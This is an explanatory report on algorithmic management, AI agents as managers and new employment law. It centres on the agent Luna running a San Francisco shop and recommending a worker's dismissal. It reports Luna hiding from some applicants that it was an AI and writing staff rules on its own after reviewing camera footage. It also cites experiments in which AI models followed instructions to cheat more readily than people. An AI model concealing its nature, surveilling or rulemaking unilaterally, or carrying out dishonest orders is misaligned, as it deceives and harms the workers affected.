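# Workplace rules for people who manage AI agents and people managed by them

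## Who manages whom when AI agents join a workplace?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, whether or not a human manager also takes part. It developed on ride-hailing and delivery apps. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, traces the research on it to a 2015 paper about how Uber managed its drivers, and describes how it has since spread to warehouses, factories, shops and hospitals. AI agents are newer. They are AI systems that use tools such as email, code or payments to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Some agents do a manager's work. Others do the work of subordinates, so an employee who has never managed anyone may have to supervise several agents.

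Older workplace rules mostly assume that the boss is a person whom a worker can find and argue with. They don't address questions that arise when software does part of the job, such as who must decide whether to dismiss someone, what the worker must be told about it, how closely a program may monitor people, who is responsible when an agent makes an expensive mistake, and how many agents one employee can sensibly oversee. Employers, unions, regulators and researchers disagree about much of this.

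### A scheduling program and an AI manager

A shop's scheduling program, for example, produces a rota from staff availability, sales forecasts and the legal limits on hours. In a nearly identical example of "AI-augmented" management from De Micheli and colleagues, the tool proposes shifts and a human manager approves them before they take effect. Someone at the firm chose this one task for the program, and it can do nothing else, such as telephone an applicant or introduce a new rule about lateness.

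Now suppose the owner tells an AI agent to staff and run the shop. The agent can write the job advertisement, interview applicants, draft the staff handbook, set the rota, message an employee who turns up late, and then judge whether the lateness broke the handbook's rule. An agent has already run a shop in San Francisco. An agent that gives people work, sets their schedules, rates them or recommends discipline is an AI manager. Unlike the scheduling program, it can make the rules as well as apply them, and it produces many messages, calls and small choices instead of a single output the owner can approve.

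Lawmakers have mostly written rules for something closer to the scheduling program. Their usual term is "automated decision system", meaning software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person. California's new statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers only software that issues a "simplified output" of this kind and materially affects people. It excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and plain databases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 947* (2026), describes such systems as typically predictive AI, which suggests that legislative staff had scoring tools in mind more than agents that hold conversations. An agent still falls under the definition whenever it rates an employee or recommends a warning, but it is much less clear whether a handbook it wrote counts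 as a simplified output.

### Four working relations

**A person supervises agents.** A supervisor of agents is a worker whose job includes directing agents, approving their actions and checking their output. For example, an insurance company might give a claims handler five agents that each read files, write to customers and propose payments. The handler gives them work, approves any payment above a limit and checks a sample of the letters.

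**An AI system manages people.** A food-delivery app offers orders to couriers, sets a price for each trip, tracks the couriers' locations and suspends the accounts of those whose ratings drop too far. Suspending or closing an account is called deactivation, and for someone who gets work only through the app, it amounts to a lay-off or a dismissal. The system behind the app can do all this with a few fixed rules, without being an agent.

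**An agent manages other agents.** For example, a software firm gives one agent a list of two hundred faults. That agent assigns each fault to another agent, tests the fixes and rejects some of them. No person takes orders from an agent in this arrangement, but an employee usually has to vouch for the result and may see only what the first agent does.

**A person works beside a robot.** De Micheli and colleagues summarise three degrees of contact defined by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. In co-existence, the human and robot only cross paths, as when a transport robot passes a warehouse supervisor. In cooperation, they do different subtasks towards the same result. In collaboration, they work on the same object at the same time, and the division of tasks changes as they work.

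Real jobs mix these arrangements. A warehouse robot can carry goods past a worker and, when management software controls it, also assign that worker's next task. The claims handler who supervises five agents may also work under a program that counts the handler's approvals per hour.

In all four relations the employer is still a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can sign contracts, own property and answer in court. An AI agent is neither. It has no money of its own to pay wages or damages, and a duty that rested on it alone would protect nobody. The recent texts take the same approach. SB 947 defines an employer as "a person" who employs someone or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, whether directly or "through an agent or any other person". "Agent" here most naturally has its old legal meaning of somebody with authority to act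 for another, but a company that lets a program set the hours meets the definition even if the program is not an "agent", because the company still controls the hours. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, defines a digital labour platform as a "natural or legal person". Where an employment relationship exists, it also requires national law to make clear who bears the employer's obligations.

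De Micheli and colleagues describe algorithmic management as a "third element" that stands between workers and employers and shapes contract terms, the assignment of tasks and the handling of disputes. This seems right as a description of who holds power day to day, but it does not change who bears the legal duty. The law leaves open which person inside the firm should have noticed a mistake, and managers are aware of this. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers who use such tools. Its report *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* found that 28% of them reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and that no other concern was more common.

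### The steps of a managerial decision

A decision about a worker, such as whether a call centre should give her a written warning, passes through several steps, and software may do any of them. "The algorithm fired her" is therefore usually too crude a description to base rules on.

1. *Collect data.* Software logs the length of each call, the minutes away from the desk and perhaps the tone of the worker's voice.
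2. *Score.* A program turns the logs into a number, a rating or a place on a leaderboard.
3. *Recommend.* The system flags everyone below a threshold and proposes a warning.
4. *Decide.* A team leader, or the system itself, settles whether the warning goes out.
5. *Tell the worker.* A letter, a meeting or a notification on a phone conveys the decision, with or without reasons.
6. *Hear the appeal.* The worker disputes the record, and someone looks at the case again.

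De Micheli and colleagues sort management software into three levels of autonomy, which fit this sequence fairly well. In AI-assisted management, the software produces a score and a manager interprets it. In AI-augmented management, the software also makes a recommendation. In AI-automated management, it decides with little or no human involvement. They find that most systems now used in European firms assist or augment, but that even these often make work more intense. A capable agent could go further and carry out all six steps, including replying to appeals against its own decisions.

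Lawyers draw their main distinction at the fourth step, between sole reliance, where no human takes part in the decision, and primary reliance, where a human does but the system's output is the main ground. A team leader who opens the file, sees a score of 41 out of 100 and clicks "approve" has moved the firm from sole to primary reliance, but may have changed little else. If a faulty headset dropped the worker's calls and the log recorded the gaps as idle time, the error came in at the first step, and the team leader would see no sign of it at the fourth. A human reviewer, meaning a person who checks an automated decision before or after it takes effect, can only correct errors that are visible in the information they get from the earlier steps.

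The Platform Work Directive follows roughly the same order as the list, starting with limits on the data a platform may process, then information and human oversight, and finally explanation and review.

### How common algorithmic management is

The most quoted figures on algorithmic management come from an OECD survey. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer labour law blog, gives the number of managers surveyed as 6,047. In the United States, 90% of managers worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. The average for the four European countries was 79%, with little variation between them (81% in France, 76% in Italy), and the figure for Japan was 40%.

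These rates are high in good part because the OECD used a broad definition, as it acknowledges. It listed fifteen uses of software and counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of them. Four concern instruction: allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients and telling people how to do a task. Seven concern monitoring, including of working time, work speed, location, fatigue and the content or tone of calls and emails. The other four concern evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, punishing poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. The software need not involve AI, so an ordinary rota program or a digital time clock counts.

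In the European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67% reported tools that monitor them, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% reported software that rewards good performance and 14% reported software that penalizes poor performance. The United States was an outlier, with more than three-quarters of managers saying their firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools. American and European managers who both say their firms use algorithmic management may therefore be describing quite different workplaces.

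A firm that owns a tool does not necessarily use it on every worker, so surveys of workers better indicate how many people are affected. De Micheli and colleagues rely mainly on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which puts the share of EU workers under algorithmic management at 42.3%, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. Other surveys from the same year produced very different estimates.

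| Source, 2024 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers, 27 EU countries | 42.3% of workers |
| Special Eurobarometer 554 | Workers, 27 EU countries | 51.3% of workers |
| ESENER, EU-OSHA's enterprise survey | Firms, 27 EU countries | 14.5% of firms |
| OECD employer survey | Managers, four EU countries | 79% of firms |

Wording accounts for some of the spread. The Working Conditions Survey asked about monitoring by "a computer programme", while the OECD asked about software that partly or fully automates monitoring, which is a broader category. Firm size probably matters too. Large companies adopt these tools more often, and a count of firms gives a small bakery the same weight as a car plant. The surveys also rank countries differently. Denmark leads the Working Conditions Survey but falls below the EU average in the Eurobarometer. De Micheli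 and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports no clear benchmark, and that seems right. If one number is needed, 42% is the most defensible because it comes from workers in every member state. It may be low, since the same study reports that many workers do not know about the software their managers use. The study uses a model to project that the share will rise to 55.5% in the medium term.

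The questions date from 2024 and are about software in general, so they cannot show how many people now take instructions from an AI agent.

### Five legal texts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and protects personal data, including workers', in every kind of workplace. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, a case may therefore depend on whether human participation means the decision was not solely automated, however much weight the algorithm's recommendation carried.

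The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk and treats several uses in employment as high-risk. It covers only AI, so it excludes much of the simpler software in the OECD's list. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the first outright prohibitions in force since 2 February 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for employment were due the same day, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private firm that installs a rating tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk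 rules indefinitely.

The Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms that organise work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national legislation that puts the directive into effect.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for platform work. The convention covers platform workers whatever their contracts call them, although a country may exclude limited categories where special problems arise. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent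 work in the platform economy* (2026), the treaty binds only countries that ratify it and enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it could not take effect before June 2027.

California's SB 947 governs the use of automated decision systems in discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. It applies to public and private employers of any size. Earlier versions also required notices and data access for deactivation, but legislators removed this from the main duties before the final vote, an important change for people who work through apps.

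In December 2026, a warehouse worker in Turin with a grievance about a rating tool can invoke the GDPR and the AI Act's outright prohibitions, but little else among these five. A courier in the same city should also have the Directive's protections, if Italy has legislated on time. An office worker in Sacramento must wait until July for SB 947, though CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm that advises on the statute, notes that California's anti-discrimination regulations on automated decision systems have applied since October 2025.

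## What happens when an AI agent manages people?

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened it in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July the lab dismissed one of the shop's workers on Luna's recommendation. The press reported this as the first time an AI had fired a human, which overstates what happened. The case is still the most detailed publicly documented example so far of an AI agent managing staff.

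### An agent opens a shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna then designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also has email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes it making dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board", which presumably means people at Andon Labs.

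The lab, not Luna, employs the workers. It guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports three hires before the dismissal, one of them part-time.

Luna has not made a profit. The bank balance was $61,186 after about five months, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME magazine's report. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says the shop is "down $62k", probably mistaking the money left for the money lost. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the losses to the agent's decisions. Luna did make some poor purchases, such as 1,000 toilet seat covers for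 a single staff bathroom. But the rent is $7,500 a month, and if it came out of the same budget, five months' rent would account for nearly all of the fall in the balance. Many human shopkeepers also lose that much in their first few months.

### How Luna hired

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Computer science students also applied out of curiosity, but Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience.

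Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". A much larger experiment suggests that this worry was exaggerated, which weakens the business case for concealment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% picked the AI. The AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers and 17% better retention after 30 days. But human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment supports using AI as an interviewer more than as a boss.

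SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. With so few workers, the gap could have an innocent cause, such as experience. It could also be an unfair result of how the agent handles pay requests. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter apparently written by an AI agent, the lab's research found that its AI managers raised their pay offers when applicants asked. A manager that agrees to most requests will pay more to whoever asks for more, which can produce unequal pay even if the manager never considers anybody's sex.

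### A lenient manager with a bad memory

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota. It emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in.

According to SUCCESS, Luna also reviewed camera footage of the staff, saw an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, and updated the staff handbook. Shops often have rules about phones, but it is unusual for the same agent to watch the footage, judge the conduct and write the rule, apparently without anyone else considering whether the slow hour justified the phone use. Monitoring law governs whether an employer may use cameras this way.

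In most other respects Luna was easy to work for. Andon Labs studied how Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm, managed staff over four months. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises reporting by The Decoder, the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. According to LobsterBlog, seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. Luna usually replied to lateness with "no worries", and it also offered to lend an employee money.

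This kindness caused a legal problem. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. California law can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day of work. LobsterBlog calls the episode a violation, TechFeed calls it a possible one, and The Hustle says that Luna "nearly" broke the law. Limits on working time exist partly because workers who need money will agree to too many hours, so a manager that says yes to everybody is badly suited to enforcing them.

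Staff also had trouble when Luna was unavailable. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop had no authority to take any form of payment. The purchase took about two weeks of email, and the mugs arrived broken. An employee with a human manager would probably have had a number to call, or would have taken the cash and explained later.

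### The dismissal, step by step

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months has to store older documents and search for them when it needs them. A stored rule has no effect if nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

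The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts they were working alone, and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. According to the lab, the employee also bought food for themselves on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff intervened, telling Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Luna found the handbook and noticed the pattern.

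Even then, Luna first recommended a warning. TechFeed describes this as only an oral caution, while 凤凰网 describes formal steps such as a meeting or a written warning. The lab's staff replied that they had already held several formal conversations with the employee, including a written warning according to TechFeed. Luna then reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

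People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that a human hold the conversation. Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, said the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that it was neither.

The accounts conflict on who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with the lab's finding that its agents never warned anyone for lateness, or with Luna's first recommendation, which makes little sense if it had already given several warnings. 凤凰网's summary of TIME's report, Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), says, more plausibly, that the lab's own people held the earlier conversations, away from Luna.

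If it is right, the employee was getting two different messages. Someone who texts their manager that the bus is late, and gets the reply "no worries" week after week, would reasonably conclude that punctuality didn't matter much. Then somebody from the parent company takes them aside and says that it does. Andon Labs can fairly answer that its formal conversations removed any doubt, and 17 late arrivals is a lot. But a firm that lets an agent handle daily messages while people handle discipline has to make sure that both tell employees the same thing.

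### Did an AI fire someone?

Across the six steps of a managerial decision, Luna kept an incomplete record, did not score it until a person asked, and then made a recommendation. A person started the process, supplied the fact that changed the recommendation, approved the result and told the worker. This was at most primary reliance on Luna, and arguably less. Whether the process would satisfy California's SB 947 is a separate legal question.

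Andon Labs called the case "a single event" and acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. LobsterBlog goes further and says the lab made clear that it wanted the employee dismissed. The published prompts don't quite show that, but most human managers told by head office to consider whether someone was "really the right fit" would know which answer head office expected. The review of the recommendation is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers already knew the employee's history and worked for the organisation that had raised the question.

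However, Luna added to what the lab had told it. It gathered the evidence, identified breaches other than lateness and offered a milder option, and many human resources departments would be satisfied with the resulting file.

### The same case with other models

Reports differ on which version of Claude was running. The Star and TechFeed name Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model. Opus 4.8 is more likely because the first two reports draw on the lab's account of the dismissal. The lab may also have changed models after the shop opened, which would explain the discrepancy.

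AI models differ in how they manage people. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In general, the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. The lab later tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, and it chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. LobsterBlog reports a similar spread in the lab's tests of conflicts between staff and business. GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. A firm that switches to a newer model may therefore give its workers a stricter manager, even if the agent's name and the handbook stay the same.

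Three runs per model is very few, and every run concerned the same employee. The replays also started from a file that people had assembled, so they show what a model recommends when someone asks about a late employee, but not whether it would have noticed the lateness by itself, which Luna failed to do.

Luna made the opposite mistake when it looked for a replacement. One applicant's record contained several warning signs, but the models recommended hiring them in all 21 replays, even treating frequent job changes as evidence of broad experience. When the lab reminded the models of the problems with the dismissed employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab then made one successful reference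 check a condition of employment, and the applicant did not get the job.

The simplest explanation for both episodes is that the models give great weight to whatever they are responding to. They focus on an employee's faults when asked whether the employee fits, and on an applicant's strengths when the applicant is friendly. Reminders help for a while, but a fixed condition, such as "no offer without a reference", worked better because it did not depend on the agent remembering why references matter.

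### What the staff thought, and how far the case generalises

The dismissed worker is unnamed, and the public account of their conduct comes mostly from the employer. A colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires was not much troubled. He found the dismissed worker unreliable and strange to work with, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make money. He called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager "a damn near non-entity". Other employees also described a relaxed manager who told them not to worry about lateness.

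The case also alarmed some advocates, who warned of "robo-bosses", according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a December 2026 radio episode about the shop. Petersson says that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, so the experiment gives no sign that AI managers are harsher. But he also says that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" and to pursue goals, and that if such models can dismiss people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

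Both of these claims are plausible, and one shop cannot settle either. Its few workers know they are part of an experiment, and their pay does not depend on the shop's success. Their employer, Andon Labs, is a research company that benefits from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. That is too dismissive, because the lab also published a good deal that reflected badly on its own agent. Still, the lab chose the set-up, wrote the prompts and selected which logs to describe.

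The case is good evidence that an agent can recruit staff with almost no help, write a reasonable disciplinary rule, fail to apply it for weeks, and argue competently for dismissal once somebody asks. It doesn't show how often any of this would happen elsewhere. It is especially weak evidence about firms under financial pressure, where the people who review an agent's recommendation may have less time to check whether it is fair and less interest in doing so.

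The Stockholm café is some evidence that the San Francisco shop was not a fluke. Its lead agent, Mona, directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. The Hustle reports that Mona mostly coped with European regulations and staffing, but by mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of about $21,000 and made only about $5,700 in sales. Mona was lenient in much the same way as Luna, but the same lab built both agents, so the café is not an independent test.

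### A benchmark for AI managers

Researchers can run many more trials in a simulation than in a shop. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Manager Agent problem and provides MA-Gym, a free software environment for testing agents on it. The agent receives a complex goal and must break it into tasks, work out which tasks depend on others, assign tasks to human and AI workers, follow progress, adapt to changes and keep the people who commissioned the work informed.

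The paper models this as a partially observable stochastic game. "Partially observable" means the manager sees only some of what is happening. It may know that a report is late, for example, but not that the person writing it is stuck. "Stochastic" means the same action can have different results, and "game" means several participants act, each with their own aims. This describes ordinary management fairly well, and it helps explain why skill at single tasks does not guarantee skill at running a team.

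Masters and colleagues tested managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 20 workflows. The agents struggled to complete the goal, obey the constraints and finish quickly all at once. The difficulty with constraints is the most worrying for workers, because limits on hours and rules of fair procedure are constraints. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models are much more capable, so the result is better evidence of what makes management hard than of what current agents can't do. The workers in MA-Gym are also simulated, so they can't resent their manager, look for another job or file a grievance.

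### How people respond to automated managers

Experiments with real people fill part of this gap. Most involve simple software or an imagined supervisor, rather than an agent that chats with staff all day. The results vary widely depending on what the software does.

Workers may prefer to have software rather than a person assign their tasks. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Half of the workers got their lists of products to collect from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got them from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and collected products 16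 to 18% more efficiently. This is probably because people suspect a human distributor of giving the easy lists to friends. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers found it again with other warehouse workers.

In an early experiment, *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Lee asked people to evaluate managerial decisions made by either an algorithm or a person. Participants thought the two were about equally fair when assigning work and making schedules, but they thought the algorithm was less fair when hiring and evaluating workers, and they trusted it less with those decisions. These results suggest that staff would accept a rota from an AI manager more readily than a recommendation to dismiss someone, even if the same model produced both.

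*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment that separated the quality of automated feedback from people's feelings about it. A company's employees received performance feedback from an AI or from human managers, and the researchers varied what employees were told about its source. The AI's feedback improved performance. Telling employees that it came from an AI reduced performance, though less so among those who had been at the firm longer. An employer that hides the source to avoid this effect will find the secret hard to keep, and employees who discover it may distrust later feedback from anyone. The difference between newer and longer-serving employees suggests that it is better to build trust in the firm before relying on automated feedback.

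Being watched by software seems to bother people more than being watched by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 participants in total. Some recalled being monitored, some generated ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly evaluated them, and some imagined working in a call centre. Participants under algorithmic surveillance generally felt less autonomy and criticised the monitoring more, and they performed worse in the idea-generation tasks. When the researchers described the algorithm's purpose as helping people improve instead of evaluating them, participants felt more autonomy and were less inclined to resist. The studies were short, and people who intend to resist may not do so, but the results cast doubt on the belief that closer automated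 monitoring simply gets more work out of people.

The most encouraging finding is that people follow unethical instructions less often when their supervisor is an AI rather than a human. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2024), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found this consistently across four experiments with 1,701 participants, including one with real money at stake. This appears to be partly because participants attributed less of a mind to the AI, so the protection may weaken as agents become more personable. Luna, for example, has a name and talks to people on the phone, and journalists often call it "she".

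The protection also depends on the AI manager's subordinates being people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants instructed either other people or AI models to do tasks such as reporting the result of a die roll, where a false report paid more. When told to cheat outright, human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models complied far more often. A human bookkeeper may therefore object to a dishonest order from an AI manager, while another AI agent is more likely to carry it out.

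## Must a human decide on discipline and dismissal?

People at Andon Labs voluntarily reviewed Luna's recommendation before they dismissed the employee who had been late. From July 2027, SB 947 will require California employers to do something similar when they rely mainly on software to discipline or dismiss staff. European law already restricts such decisions. These laws contain three different rules, though people often describe them all as keeping a "human in the loop".

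The weakest rule is a ban on sole reliance, which requires a person to take some part in the decision. In the case of the call centre worker who scored 41 out of 100, the firm complies if her team leader opens the file and clicks "approve". A duty to corroborate is stricter. If the score is the main ground for the warning, the team leader must find something that supports it, perhaps by listening to some of the worker's calls, and disregard the score if nothing does. A human-decision rule requires a person to take the decision in every case, even if the software played only a small part. It can still demand less than a duty to corroborate, because it settles only who decides. A team leader who glances at the score, agrees with it and signs the letter has arguably taken the decision without corroborating anything.

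### What SB 947 requires

The final text of SB 947 bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The statute lists evidence the reviewer may use: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

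The duty is weaker than it first appears, because the reviewer can skip the list and instead use the data that the system collected or used to produce its output. In the call centre, that is the same log that recorded dropped calls as idle time. A reviewer who compared the score with the log could catch an arithmetic error or a mix-up between two employees, but not a faulty headset. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to go through the evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That advice is sensible but goes beyond what the statute requires.

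The statute also leaves "primarily" undefined. An employer whose software flags somebody could ask a manager to write down two other complaints, then claim it relied mainly on those. The burden of proof makes this harder, because once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met its duties to corroborate and notify. This matters because the employer has the logs and the employee usually doesn't. But the clause contains a drafting slip. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from earlier versions, while the main duties apply to discipline and termination. An employer that used scores to choose people for lay-offs might argue that the burden never shifted, because a lay-off is neither discipline nor deactivation.

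The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A firm that dismissed 200 people without corroboration would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted once, a trivial sum for a large company. Other remedies are more of a deterrent. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the Commissioner's remedies. Employees can complain to the Commissioner, but SB 947 gives them no right to sue. Their lawyers may still try to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek some labour penalties on the state's behalf.

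### From SB 7 to SB 947

The Legislature had passed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. It protected independent contractors as well as employees and required employers to give them written notice before using a system for decisions about them (LegiScan, *CA SB7*). It also banned employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss workers (AGORA, *California SB 7*, 2025).

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, he objected that the bill imposed notices on "any business using even the most innocuous tools". SB 7 would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, and he defended those ratings as a way to reward good employees. He shared the concern of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, about discipline and dismissal, but wanted to see first how well the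 state's new privacy regulations worked. This last reason was the weakest, because he said the regulations would help workers understand how automated systems use their data. A worker can understand how a system produced a score without any human having considered whether the score justifies dismissal.

McNerney returned with SB 947, which dropped the advance notices but was in some ways tougher than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) notes a new ban on systems that try to predict employees' future behaviour, such as misconduct or resignation. The bill then became narrower as it moved through the Legislature.

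| | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Deactivation | Covered | Covered | Dropped from the main duties |
| What triggers human review | Primary reliance | Any assistance from a system | Primary reliance |
| What the reviewer must do | Review other evidence | Investigate independently | Corroborate |
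| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Workers' own right to sue | No | Yes | No |

Employers' groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce fought the March version. According to the Senate labour committee's analysis, they complained that a system would trigger a full investigation whether it contributed 1% or 99% of a decision. They also argued that the ban on prediction would outlaw tools that banks use to detect fraud, and that the right to sue would expose small firms to expensive litigation over any misstep. The first objection was a good one, because a manager who looks at an automated attendance chart before giving a warning she had already decided on hardly needs an independent investigation. By June legislators had restored the test of primary reliance and removed workers' right to sue. CalMatters' record of the bill's versions shows that later amendments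 replaced "worker" with "employee", took out deactivation, and allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law rather than requiring it.

Uber and Lyft had pushed for SB 947 to exclude contractors. They pointed out that a 2025 law, AB 1340, lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively over deactivations, and that the voter-approved Proposition 22 already provides for appeals. They argued that SB 947 would replace negotiated rules with fixed ones. This is a fair point about ride-hailing drivers, at least where bargaining produces an agreement, but AB 1340 does not cover other people who get work through apps.

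The amendment also removed protection for the workers in the sponsors' most striking examples. The California Federation of Labor Unions had described contractors who deliver parcels through the Amazon Flex app. According to the federation, the app penalises drivers for delays caused by traffic jams or locked gates, and can dismiss them automatically with little chance of appeal. The federation also described nurses whose pay an app sets by algorithm. SB 947 as signed protects these drivers and nurses only if they are legally employees.

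The federation's evidence about ordinary employees was weaker. It cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial website, in which 60% of managers used AI for major decisions about workers and a fifth of those, which would be 12% of all managers, let AI make final decisions with no human input. Such a poll is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, and local governments complained that nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing these systems. The sponsors' best reply was that the bill let employers keep their tools and required only a check before someone lost a job.

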